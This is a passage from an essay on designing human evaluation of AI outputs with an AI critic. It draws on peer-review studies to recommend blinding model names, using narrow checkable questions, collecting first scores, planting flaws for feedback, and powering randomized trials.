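The critic probably shouldn't give an overall verdict, because judges may rely on it too much and the verdict may not follow from the criticisms. In *Beyond Final Decisions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote a summary, criticisms and suggestions for a paper and then decided whether to accept it. The criticisms did not consistently support the decisions. The main analysis used a small, old model, so the best current critics may be more consistent.

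Hiding model names is cheap, and it matters most when a developer compares a new model with a famous rival.

The COBPeer results suggest asking judges about one checkable fact at a time. "Does the source give this date?" should work better than "Is the report well sourced?" The judge can then decide separately whether the problems are serious enough to fail the output. Without that second step, judges using a long form could reject good outputs for trivial gaps. The form should also end with an open question, because nobody can list every possible flaw in advance.

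Asking judges to score an output before they see the critique limits the critic's influence and also gives the developer a first score to compare with the final one. The comparison shows how much judges changed their scores and, on outputs with known flaws, whether they changed them in the right direction. Because judges who commit to a score first may resist correct criticism, developers might ask for first scores on only a random sample of outputs.

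Feedback to judges has the weakest record, but most of the feedback in the journal trials was not very informative. Reviewers could learn from an editor's rating how good their review was overall, but not which errors they had missed. A developer who plants flaws in some outputs can show judges which ones they missed. The *BMJ* results suggest doing this regularly, since one short course gave no lasting advantage.

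Developers can test all six changes more easily than journals can. They have thousands of outputs, can assign them to judges at random, and can plant flaws in some of them. If judges currently catch 60% of the flaws, a trial would need about 350 flawed outputs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%. The trial would also need plenty of sound outputs, so that a change that only makes judges harsher isn't mistaken for an improvement.
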